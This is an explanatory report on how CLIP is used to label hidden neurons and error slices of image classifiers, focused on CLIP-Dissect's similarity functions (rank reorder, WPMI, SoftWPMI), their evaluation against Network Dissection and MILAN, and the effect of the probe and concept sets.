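# Describing the neurons and errors of image classifiers in words with CLIP

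## What the methods try to do, and the parts they share

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns images into vectors and the other turns text into vectors in the same space, called the CLIP space, so comparing two vectors measures how well an image fits a phrase. Researchers have used this to describe parts of other vision models in words, mostly image classifiers trained on numbered categories without any text. This report calls the classifier being studied the target model. The two main tasks are to describe a single component of the target model and to describe the inputs it gets wrong.

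Work on ResNet-50, a widely used classifier with 50 layers, provides an example of the first task. The standard version was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its inner layers contain thousands of units that nobody assigned a role. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) picked some of these units at random and looked for words that fit the photographs that activated them. Their method labelled one unit "graduating" and another "nursery".

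For the second task, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, trained a model to sort faces into "old" and "young". They used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which age and gender are already correlated, and strengthened the correlation by choosing training images in which old men and young women were overrepresented. The model relied on gender as a shortcut and had trouble with old women and young men. A developer could not see this from the overall error rate, but would know where to look if given the phrase "old women". An error slice is a group of inputs like this, with a recognisable shared property and a markedly higher error rate.

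In both cases someone has a pile of images and wants a phrase for what they have in common.

### Neurons, channels and activations

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which takes in numbers and outputs new ones. A neuron is one unit of a layer. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, that unit is a channel, a small filter that the network applies at every position of the layer's input. Each channel outputs a map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern is present and low elsewhere. In the last block of ResNet-50, the grid is 7 by 7 for an image of the usual size.

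Following earlier work, Oikarinen and Weng call a channel a "neuron". They average the channel's map to get one number per image, the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" on an image when this number is high. Averaging loses spatial information, which they name as the main limitation of their method compared with previous work. For example, a map with the value 49 at one position and 0 at the other 48 has the same average as a map with the value 1 everywhere, although the first suggests a small, sharp detail and the second a faint property of the whole picture.

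Each neuron in a classifier's final layer stands for one class and so has a known name, but the hidden neurons in earlier layers have no names.

### How CLIP scores a picture against a phrase

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the web. The measure of fit is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

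$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and lengths of 5 each, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96.

Training proceeds in batches. From a batch of *N* pairs, the image encoder produces *N* image vectors and the text encoder *N* text vectors, and the computer works out the similarity of every image with every text. With four pairs there are sixteen similarities, of which four belong to real pairs and twelve to mismatched ones. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the four and lower the twelve. For image *i*, with *s<sub>ij</sub>* as its similarity to text *j*, the quantity to minimise is

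$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where τ is a scaling constant that the model also learns. The loss is small when an image's own text outscores all the others in the batch. A mirror-image term does the same for each text against all the images. OpenAI, in its announcement *CLIP*, explained the choice of this "contrastive" objective by its cost: the team had first explored an image-to-text approach, and the switch saved a significant amount of computation.

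CLIP learned whatever helps match web images to their captions, using data that OpenAI describes as unfiltered and highly noisy. A high similarity between an image and a phrase therefore means that the phrase resembles the text people put beside such images. That text usually, but not always, describes what the image shows.

Once trained, CLIP can classify images into categories it has no labelled examples of, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes each candidate category as a short text ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), and the text encoder turns these into vectors. CLIP then predicts the text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. In 2021, Radford and colleagues reported 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its labelled training images, but they also found CLIP weak at some tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.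 The methods for describing neurons and errors score images against texts in the same way, but they replace the class names with a concept set, which may hold thousands of ordinary words or phrases.

### Images as the common ground

A target model trained without text has its own feature space, whose coordinates have no fixed relation to those of CLIP. Comparing the activation of a ResNet-50 neuron directly with a direction in CLIP space is therefore meaningless. But both models accept images, so the same photographs can go through both. Each photograph then has an activation from the neuron and a set of similarity scores from CLIP, which can be compared image by image.

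Suppose a neuron's activations on five photographs are 9, 8, 1, 0 and 0. CLIP's similarity scores for the same photographs, in the same order, are 0.30, 0.28, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.14 with "graduation", and 0.15, 0.14, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.16 with "kitchen". "Graduation" is the better label because its scores are high for the photographs that activate the neuron most. This comparison doesn't require anyone to know what the photographs show. The photographs used this way are called the probe set, and the ones that best represent a neuron, usually those with the highest activations, are called its exemplars.

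Errors are described in much the same way, except that each image has a mark of "right" or "wrong" instead of an activation. Jain and colleagues search CLIP's vectors, rather than the classifier's own features, for what the mistakes have in common. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly may have memorised the few old women it saw, so that their vectors are far from those of old women in new photographs and the images no longer form a group. CLIP's vectors do not depend on the classifier's training set, and CLIP has a text encoder that can supply the caption.

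CLIP-Dissect and the "failure directions" of Jain and colleagues both rely on this matching through images. A failure direction is the vector in CLIP space that best separates the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. The other route is to learn a mapping between the feature spaces. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) fit an aligner, a linear map that predicts CLIP's vector for an image from the target model's features for the same image. They contrast this with the two earlier methods, which need probe sets or exemplars to connect to CLIP space. The aligner also learns from images passed through both models, but it only has to be trained once. Afterwards, a new phrase needs only one pass through the text encoder to be directly comparable with the aligned features of any image.

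### Two predecessors: Network Dissection and MILAN

Attempts to name neurons automatically are older than CLIP. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built a dataset called Broden by merging several existing collections in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials down to the pixel. Textures and scenes carried labels for whole images, and a program gave each pixel one of eleven colour names. The result covered 1,197 concepts. Their procedure treats each neuron as if it were a tool for outlining a concept, and asks how good its outlines are:

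1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the neuron's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's values exceed, over all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and keep the regions above the threshold.
4. Compare these regions with the regions that people labelled with the concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. With *M<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) for the regions where neuron *k* fires on image *x*, and *L<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) for those that carry the label *c*,

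$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04, and gave it the concept with the highest score. This is a lenient threshold, since a neuron's regions and a concept's regions that each cover 1,000 pixels need to share only about 77. But a cut-off of 0.5% keeps scores low for large things. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, even a neuron that fired only inside it would score at most about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable.

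People also checked the labels for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, in a version trained on photographs of places. Among the neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 91% of the labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden's colours and textures matched only a minority of what those neurons respond to.

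Bau and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether single neurons are worth naming. They rotated the space of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer holds the same information and supports the same classifications, but the number of distinct concepts that had a detector among the units fell by 80%. Individual neurons therefore match human concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do, at least in that network and by that measure.

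Network Dissection is limited to the concepts labelled in Broden. A neuron that responds to anything else gets a low score, however clear its role, and adding a concept means labelling pixels. A later version took its labels from a segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically, but Oikarinen and Weng point out that somebody still had to label pixels to train that model.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, dropped the fixed vocabulary. Their system, MILAN, represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked, and writes a free description of them. To teach it this, they collected exemplars for about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models and had three people describe each set, which gave some 60,000 descriptions. They then trained a captioning model on these and let it choose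 the description *d* of an exemplar set *E* that maximises

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term rewards a description that a person would be likely to give for these regions. The second penalises a description that people would give for any neuron, and λ, which Hernandez and colleagues set to 0.2, controls the strength of the penalty. They include the penalty because people's descriptions tend to be accurate but generic. For example, human annotators described one neuron as "text" although it responded specifically to text on screens.

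On networks held out from training, MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than Network Dissection's. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.35 and Network Dissection 0.25 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The comparison somewhat favours MILAN because it learned from human phrasing, while Network Dissection gives one-word labels. MILAN was less dependable with unfamiliar material, and in one case described brass instruments as "noodle dishes".

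CLIP made both kinds of preparation unnecessary. The probe set needs no labels, the concept set can be any list of words, and nobody has to collect descriptions of neurons or train a captioner. People still had to write the 400 million captions CLIP was trained on, but researchers do not have to repeat that work for each new concept or network. However, the descriptions now depend on how well CLIP performs. Oikarinen and Weng warn that their method works well only on concepts and images that CLIP handles well, and may fail on specialised material such as astronomical images.

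### Descriptions of inputs and claims about causes

A label such as "graduating" is a claim that images of graduations make the neuron fire. It is usually based on the images with the highest activations and leaves out weaker responses. Hernandez and colleagues call their descriptions "partial" and potentially "noisy". The label also does not describe the neuron's effect on the classifier's output. The neuron may push the classifier towards a certain class, or later layers may ignore it.

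The MILAN paper used its method to look for face neurons in classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with all faces blurred to protect privacy. It found 142 such neurons, compared with 213 in the same architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet. Blurring had evidently not stopped the models from acquiring neurons that respond to faces. But a count of labels doesn't show whether the models used those neurons to reach their decisions.

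Showing that a neuron causes errors requires intervening on it, for example by deleting it. In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues trained a small ResNet on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. When they tested it on images with randomly chosen class names in the corner, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. Based on MILAN's descriptions, they identified 300 of 1,024 neurons as related to text. They deleted these one at a time, starting with those that mattered least for accuracy on ordinary images. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading images had risen by 4.9 percentage points. Deleting neurons in the same order of importance but ignoring their descriptions raised it by less than one point. The descriptions therefore helped find candidate neurons, and deleting those neurons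 provided the evidence that they did harm.

The same caution applies to descriptions of errors. The description "old women" means that the classifier errs more often on photographs of old women, but not which feature of the photographs misleads it. In the CelebA experiment, Jain and colleagues had good reason to blame gender, because they had strengthened its correlation with age in the training data. With an ordinary dataset, the description could be just as accurate if the classifier were reacting to hair length or make-up.

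## Labelling one neuron with CLIP-Dissect, step by step

CLIP-Dissect takes a target model, a probe set of *N* images and a concept set of *M* words or phrases, and assigns each neuron one entry from the concept set. A user can change either set independently. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words as the concept set in most of their experiments. Their probe set for hidden neurons combined ImageNet's validation images, which the target model had not seen in training, and Broden's images without their annotations. They presented the method at ICLR 2023, and researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *LINE* (2026), which builds its descriptions iteratively with a language model.

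### The matrix, the vector and the label

The first step involves only CLIP. With *I<sub>i</sub>* for its vector of probe image *x<sub>i</sub>* and *T<sub>j</sub>* for its vector of concept *t<sub>j</sub>*, the products fill a matrix *P* with one row per image and one column per concept:

$$P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$$

In Oikarinen and Weng's published code, all vectors have length 1, so each entry of *P* is a cosine similarity. The text encoder receives the bare word ("dog") rather than a sentence such as "a photo of a dog". With the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and 20,000 words, *P* has a billion entries. *P* doesn't depend on the target model, so the same *P* can be used for every neuron of every network.

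The second step involves only the target model. Every probe image goes through it, and the program records how strongly neuron *k* responds to each one:

$$q_k = \big[\,g(A_k(x_1)),\; \ldots,\; g(A_k(x_N))\,\big]$$

Here *A<sub>k</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the neuron's activation map for image *i*, and *g* is the function that reduces the map to a single number, normally by averaging. For some neurons in early layers, Oikarinen and Weng took the maximum instead, to make their labels comparable with the human descriptions collected for MILAN. The method also works on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. For these models, the code uses the neuron's value at the first position of the sequence instead of averaging.

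Both *q<sub>k</sub>* and each column of *P* now hold one number per image, in the same order. The third step compares *q<sub>k</sub>* with every column and picks the concept whose column is most similar:

$$\text{label of neuron } k = t_l, \qquad l = \arg\max_m \; \mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k; P)$$

In the earlier example of "graduation" and "kitchen", *P* would have five rows and two columns, and *q* would be (9, 8, 1, 0, 0). The better-matching column is easy to see there, but with 50,000 rows and 20,000 columns, a program needs an exact rule for "most similar". Whether the method works depends on which rule is chosen.

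### Cosine similarity and rank reorder

Oikarinen and Weng compared four similarity functions. The simplest is the cosine between the activation vector and the concept's column, written *P*<sub>:,*m*</sub>:

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k; P) = \frac{P_{:,m}^{\top}\, q_k}{\|P_{:,m}\|\,\|q_k\|}$$

Cosine similarity performs badly, giving an adequate label for only one of eight hidden neurons that Oikarinen and Weng show. They suspect that it puts too much weight on images that do not activate the neuron.

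Suppose, for example, that a neuron has an activation of 1 on two photographs of graduations and 0 on 998 other photographs. The word "graduation" scores 0.30 on the two and 0.15 on each of the others, while an unrelated word scores 0.20 on the two and 0.09 on each of the others. "Graduation" fits the two photographs better, but its cosine is only 0.089, compared with 0.099 for the unrelated word. The 998 photographs add nothing to the numerator, since their activation is 0, but they account for nearly all of the column's length in the denominator. A word can therefore have the higher cosine because CLIP gives it low scores on images that don't activate the neuron.

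Rank reorder compares orderings. It takes the neuron's activations and deals them out again in the order that CLIP's scores suggest: the image with the highest score for the concept receives the highest activation, the next image the second highest, and so on. This gives a rearranged vector *q′<sub>k</sub>*, and the similarity is the distance from the original, with a minus sign:

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k; P) = -\,\|q'_k - q_k\|_p$$

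The first three photographs of the earlier example have activations 9, 8 and 1. CLIP's scores for "graduation" (0.30, 0.28, 0.15) rank them in the same order, so the activations stay in place and the similarity is 0, the highest possible value. The scores for "kitchen" (0.15, 0.14, 0.29) rank the third photograph first and the second last, so the rearranged vector is (8, 1, 9). With *p* = 3, the similarity is about −9.5.

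Oikarinen and Weng used *p* = 3 and only the 5% of images with the highest activations, which removes most of the irrelevant images. A word's CLIP scores can put the images in the correct order even if the word fits none of them. To correct for this, their published code divides the error by the square root of the word's average CLIP score on the images, so that words with a better overall fit get a smaller error. The formula does not include this correction.

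### WPMI: fit, less what fits every neuron

The other two functions are based on probabilities. Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) starts from the set *B<sub>k</sub>* of images that activate neuron *k* most, and asks how much more probable a concept is for these images than for the top images of neurons in general:

$$\mathrm{wpmi}(t_m, q_k) = \log p(t_m \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t_m)$$

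MILAN, the method introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, chooses the description that maximises the same quantity, but it needs two trained models to estimate the two terms. Oikarinen and Weng compute both terms from the matrix *P* in three steps.

They begin with a single image. CLIP's similarities are not probabilities, so a softmax converts each row of *P* into positive numbers that add up to 1:

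$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(a P_{im})}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(a P_{ij})}$$

This is the probability CLIP would assign to the concept when classifying the image as one of the *M* entries in the concept set. (The paper prints *N* as the upper limit of the sum, but a row of *P* has *M* entries, and the code sums over concepts.) The constant *a*, which the paper calls a temperature, controls how sharply the probabilities differ. If one concept's similarity is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability is 1.2 times as high with *a* = 2 and 2.7 times as high with *a* = 10.

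Next they extend this to the whole set. They define *p*(*t<sub>m</sub>* | *B<sub>k</sub>*) as the probability that all the images in *B<sub>k</sub>* have the concept, and multiply the probabilities for the single images, which turns into a sum once they take logarithms:

$$\log p(t_m \mid B_k) = \sum_{x_i \in B_k} \log p(t_m \mid x_i)$$

The logarithm of the softmax is *aP<sub>im</sub>* minus a quantity that is the same for every concept. So using this term alone would select the word with the highest average CLIP similarity over the neuron's top images.

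The last step estimates *p*(*t<sub>m</sub>*), the probability that the concept would describe some arbitrary set of images. Nobody knows the true distribution of such sets. Oikarinen and Weng use the top images of the other neurons as a substitute, and average over the set *C* of all neurons in the layer:

$$p(t_m) \approx \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} \; \prod_{x_i \in B_j} p(t_m \mid x_i)$$

A word that fits the top images of many neurons has a high *p*(*t<sub>m</sub>*), so subtracting the second term lowers its score more. A neuron's label therefore depends partly on the other neurons in its layer. For WPMI, Oikarinen and Weng set *a* = 2 and λ = 0.6 and used the 28 images with the highest activations.

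### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with two top images, and the concept set is "animal", "dog" and "boat". For both top images of neuron 1, CLIP gives "animal" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and "boat" 0.1. For both top images of neuron 2, it gives "animal" 0.6, "dog" 0.1 and "boat" 0.3. The fit of a word to a neuron is the product of the word's probabilities for the neuron's two top images, so the fit of "animal" to neuron 1 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

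| | animal | dog | boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to neuron 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Fit to neuron 2 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average over the layer | 0.305 | 0.085 | 0.05 |
| Score for neuron 1 (λ = 1) | −0.20 | +0.63 | −1.61 |
| Score for neuron 2 (λ = 1) | +0.17 | −2.14 | +0.59 |

Fit alone would give neuron 1 the label "animal" (0.25) rather than "dog" (0.16). But "animal" fits neuron 2 even better, so it does little to distinguish neuron 1. With λ = 1, "animal" scores log(0.25/0.305) ≈ −0.20 and "dog" scores log(0.16/0.085) ≈ +0.63, so the label becomes "dog".

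Neuron 2 shows the drawback of this correction. CLIP assigns "animal" twice the probability of "boat" on both of the neuron's images, but with λ = 1 the label is "boat", because "boat" distinguishes the neuron from neuron 1. With λ = 0.6, neuron 2's label returns to "animal" and neuron 1's remains "dog". The penalty makes labels more specific, but if it is too strong, it favours a distinctive detail over what the images mainly show.

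The scores also depend on which other words are in the concept set, because the softmax makes the probabilities of all the words sum to 1. Suppose "ferry" is added, and CLIP gives it half of the probability on neuron 2's images and almost none on neuron 1's. The probabilities of the three old words on neuron 2's images fall by half, to 0.3, 0.05 and 0.15. The probabilities on neuron 1's images barely change, but the layer averages drop, much more for "animal" than for "dog". For neuron 1, "animal" now scores +0.39 and "dog" +0.68. The label is still "dog", but the gap between the two words has shrunk from 0.83 to 0.29, even though "ferry" is unrelated to this neuron. Scores from runs with different concept sets are therefore not comparable.

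### SoftWPMI: uncertain membership

WPMI uses a fixed number of top images, but no single number suits every neuron. One neuron may respond to a rare object that appears in ten probe images, while another responds to a colour that appears in thousands. Oikarinen and Weng introduced SoftWPMI, which instead gives each probe image a probability of belonging to the neuron's set of top images.

The derivation assumes that there is a true set *B<sub>k</sub>*, containing exactly the probe images that represent the neuron's concept. Let *X<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if image *i* is in this set and 0 if it is not. The earlier product can then run over the whole probe set, since a factor raised to the power 0 is 1 and has no effect:

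$$p(t_m \mid B_k) = \prod_{x_i \in D_{\text{probe}}} p(t_m \mid x_i)^{X_i}$$

Nobody knows the values of *X<sub>i</sub>*, so the next step takes the expected value. Write *w<sub>i</sub>* for the probability that image *i* belongs to the set. With probability *w<sub>i</sub>* the factor is *p*(*t<sub>m</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*), and with probability 1 − *w<sub>i</sub>* it is 1. The expected factor is

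$$w_i \, p(t_m \mid x_i) + (1 - w_i) = 1 + w_i\,\big(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1\big)$$

If the memberships are statistically independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Taking the logarithm gives the first term of SoftWPMI:

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[p(t_m \mid B_k)\big] = \sum_{x_i \in D_{\text{probe}}} \log\Big(1 + w_i\,\big(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1\big)\Big)$$

The second term is again λ times the logarithm of the average over the layer, computed with these softened products. If every *w<sub>i</sub>* is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to WPMI.

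In practice, *w<sub>i</sub>* depends only on an image's rank. It falls linearly from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest. The computation therefore needs only 100 images per neuron. The other settings are *a* = 10 and λ = 1.

These values of *w<sub>i</sub>* are hard to interpret as probabilities, since the hundredth image is almost certain to belong to the set and the next one certain not to. Independence is also doubtful, because if the hundredth image belongs, the ninety-ninth very likely does too. The formula is easier to understand as a way of weighting the images. With 20,000 words in the concept set, the average probability of a word is 0.00005, and even a word that fits well may only reach 0.0001 or 0.0002. Raising a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002 adds about 0.046 to the sum for the top image but only about 0.003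 for the hundredth. In WPMI the same change adds 0.69 for any of the 28 images. SoftWPMI therefore uses more images than WPMI but relies much more on the first few. It also limits the effect of a stray image, because a factor can never fall below 1 − *w<sub>i</sub>*.

### Testing the labels where the right answer is known

For neurons in the final layer, the class name serves as the correct label. Oikarinen and Weng used these labels to compare the similarity functions on the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50. They used the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the concept set and counted a label as correct only if it exactly matched the neuron's class.

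With ImageNet's validation images as the probe set, cosine similarity found the right name for 15.9% of the neurons and SoftWPMI for 95.0%. Guessing would give 0.1%. The notebooks Oikarinen and Weng published with their code rerun this test and add further measures. The "mean rank" in the table is the average position of the correct name when all 1,000 are sorted by score. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the score is no better than chance at telling right labels from wrong ones.

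| Similarity function | Correct name first | Correct name in top five | Mean rank | Correct label outscores wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 15.9% | 43.8% | 22.6 | 0.48 |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 98.6% | 2.3 | 0.64 |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 98.1% | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 98.9% | 1.2 | 0.92 |

SoftWPMI, rank reorder and WPMI almost always rank the correct name among their top five. SoftWPMI is better than the other two because it ranks the correct name first more often, and because its score mostly separates its right labels from its few wrong ones. Averaged over four probe sets, its accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 68.4% for rank reorder, 61.2% for WPMI and 10.4% for cosine.

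The ranking is less clear when the concept set is the 20,000 common words. Many class names, such as "sea lion", are not on a list of single words, so Oikarinen and Weng measured how close the chosen word was in meaning to the class name. They turned both into vectors with the sentence model all-mpnet-base-v2 and took the cosine similarity. On ImageNet's validation images, WPMI scored 0.530 and SoftWPMI 0.526. SoftWPMI's lead came from probe images less like the classifier's training images. Oikarinen and Weng also chose WPMI's settings because they worked best on these same final-layer neurons, so the comparison is not entirely independent of the tuning.

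By the same measure of meaning, Network Dissection's labels for these neurons scored 0.30 and MILAN's 0.28. Network Dissection scored lower than CLIP-Dissect partly because its vocabulary, Broden, lacks most ImageNet classes. But when CLIP-Dissect was also limited to Broden's concepts, with ImageNet's photographs as the probe set, it still scored 0.42. Oikarinen and Weng also measured closeness with CLIP's own text encoder. CLIP-Dissect again scored highest, with 0.74 when limited to Broden's concepts, but MILAN (0.71) was now slightly ahead of Network Dissection (0.69). The result from the other model is more convincing, because CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose its labels and CLIP's encoder might therefore score them too highly.

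A second test gave Network Dissection better conditions. The target model was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of places. Broden contains the names of 267 of these classes. Both methods used Broden's images and concepts, but only Network Dissection used its human annotations. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 155 of the 267 neurons (58.05%) and Network Dissection for 117 (43.82%). In the notebook, the correct name was among CLIP-Dissect's first five for 86% of the neurons, so many of its errors were near misses. Because an output neuron gives a single number for the whole image, the test does not measure how well a method locates a concept within the picture, which is Network Dissection's particular strength.

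### Why output neurons are the easy case

Reaching 95% is easier than it sounds, for several reasons. The correct answer is always on the list, and few other words on the list could wrongly replace it. For example, ImageNet has no class called "animal" that could displace a breed of dog. The probe images come from the same collection as the training images, and training has pushed each output neuron to respond to only one class. CLIP also handles these classes well. The best CLIP model of 2021 could name about three quarters of ImageNet's photographs one at a time, and here CLIP has many photographs for each decision.

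The correction for common words also suits the final layer unusually well, because each class name belongs to exactly one of the 1,000 neurons, so a word that fits many of them is too general. In a hidden layer, a word that fits many neurons may still be the right label for each. If fifty neurons there all respond to dogs, "dog" has a high average over the layer, and the penalty pushes all fifty towards other words.

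A more basic difference is that nothing in training ties a hidden neuron to a single concept. Oikarinen and Weng note that some hidden neurons may have a complicated function, or different functions at different levels of activation. CLIP-Dissect still labels every neuron, because some concept always has the highest score. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that it gave neurons of ResNet-50 labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", and there is no class name to check these against. Oikarinen and Weng propose treating a neuron as interpretable only if its SoftWPMI score is above 0.16, a cut-off they chose using human ratings of hidden-neuron labels. Because scores depend on the concept set, using this cut-off with a different set would require new ratings.

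Researchers usually judge labels for hidden neurons by looking at the images that activate each neuron most, which is weaker evidence than a match with a known name. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that tests using only highly activating inputs fail basic sanity checks and are unreliable on their own. The final-layer results are good evidence that SoftWPMI can find the right word when a neuron has one clear concept, the concept is on the list and CLIP recognises it. They don't show how many hidden neurons meet these conditions.

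### Running time

CLIP-Dissect took 3 minutes and 50 seconds to label all 3,904 neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 on one Tesla P100 graphics processor, or about 17 neurons per second. On the same hardware, Oikarinen and Weng measured 55 and a half minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection. Compositional Explanations, an extension of Network Dissection that searches for logical combinations of concepts, took well over 14 hours.

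The method is fast because each additional neuron requires little work. The encoders process every image and every word once. After that, SoftWPMI only looks up the rows of *P* for a neuron's 100 top images and adds up logarithms. In Oikarinen and Weng's notebooks, scoring 1,000 neurons against 20,000 words took about five seconds with SoftWPMI and three to seven minutes with rank reorder, which has to sort the images again for every word.

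The method involves no training, so replacing a part of it also takes little compute. A new concept set requires one pass through the text encoder, and a different CLIP model requires a new *P*. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) follows the same steps and also uses SoftWPMI, but takes its image and text vectors from Mammo-CLIP, a CLIP-style model for mammograms.

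## Choosing the images, the vocabulary and the method

The quality of CLIP-Dissect's labels depends on the user's choice of probe set, concept set and CLIP model, and on whether the user gives CLIP whole images or crops and describes each neuron with one word or more. Most later methods keep the overall idea and change one of these choices.

### The probe set

A probe set has to contain images that activate the neuron, and CLIP has to recognise what those images have in common. Oikarinen and Weng compared four probe sets on the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50. The second column below gives the all-mpnet-base-v2 score for closeness in meaning, with the 20,000 common words as the concept set. The third shows how often the method picked the exact name from the 1,000 class names.

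| Probe set | Closeness in meaning | Exact name found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (training images) | 0.366 | 46.2% |
| Broden | 0.395 | 70.5% |
| ImageNet (validation images) | 0.526 | 95.0% |
| ImageNet (validation images) and Broden | 0.523 | 95.4% |

CIFAR-100 contains photographs of 100 everyday classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. It covers only part of what ResNet-50 can recognise, and its images look blurred next to those ResNet-50 was trained on. The comparison doesn't show whether the missing classes or the blur did more harm. The safest probe set is held-out data of the same kind as the target model's training data. Adding Broden made almost no difference here, but this test used output neurons, which respond to objects. Broden's textures and materials are more likely to matter for hidden neurons in early layers.

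The image set also needs enough images of each concept. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, while SoftWPMI uses the 100 images that activate a neuron most. If a neuron responds to only one class, at least half of those 100 images must show something else. A user who suspects that a neuron responds to something rare should add images of it.

An unsuitable probe set can also produce labels with high scores. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, studied a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart. They first probed it with ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with hand-outlined objects. In the range of the highest activations, the best-fitting labels included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. When they used bird photographs and a vocabulary suited to birds, the average IoU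 in that range was only 0.077. The neuron labelled "pool table" may well fire on pool tables, but the classifier's task doesn't involve them, so the label doesn't explain how the classifier recognises birds.

### Labels for things the probe images do not show

CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed to 46 of ResNet-50's 118 dog-breed neurons and the correct species to 22 of its 59 bird neurons when it used CIFAR-100 images as the probe set. Two of these correctly labeled neurons were for the little blue heron and the great white heron, and Oikarinen and Weng show them with top images of dolphins and dinosaurs.

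They report this effect without explaining it, but the scoring method could produce it. Even when none of the images contain herons, a heron neuron responds to some more than others. The images that activate it most probably share something with herons, such as a long curved outline or a grey-blue body against water. CLIP may give "little blue heron" a slightly higher score on those images for the same reason, even though that would never be the top-scoring name for any of them.

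SoftWPMI can pick up such small differences because it compares how well a word fits this neuron with how well it fits the others. Suppose, for simplicity, that each neuron has one top image. CLIP gives "killer whale" a probability of 0.2 on the heron neuron's image and 0.1 on average over the layer. It gives "little blue heron" only 0.004 on this image, but 0.001 on average. With λ = 1, "killer whale" scores log 2 ≈ 0.69 and "little blue heron" scores log 4 ≈ 1.39, so SoftWPMI ranks "little blue heron" higher even though CLIP gives "killer whale" fifty times the probability on this image. The concept set also helps, because it has to include the exact species and ImageNet's class names don't include "dolphin", which would describe the image directly.

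This is useful when the target model's training images are private or lost, because a user can still learn something from whatever images are available. Network Dissection cannot name a concept that appears in none of the images, because that concept's IoU is 0. MILAN is unlikely to name one either, because it learned from people's descriptions of what they saw.

But the method also gave wrong names to 72 of the 118 dog neurons and 37 of the 59 bird neurons, and it had no way to signal that the right images were missing. In the final layer, users can catch these mistakes by comparing the labels with the class names, but hidden neurons have no class names. Looking at the exemplars doesn't help either, because a person who sees dolphins would reject the correct label "little blue heron". When a label names something the exemplars don't show, the user needs to find new images of that thing and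 check whether the neuron responds to them.

### The concept set

Oikarinen and Weng varied the vocabulary while using ImageNet's validation images as the probe set. Closeness in meaning rose from 0.416 with the 3,000 most common English words to 0.470 with 10,000 and 0.526 with 20,000. A longer list is more likely to contain the right word or one with a similar meaning.

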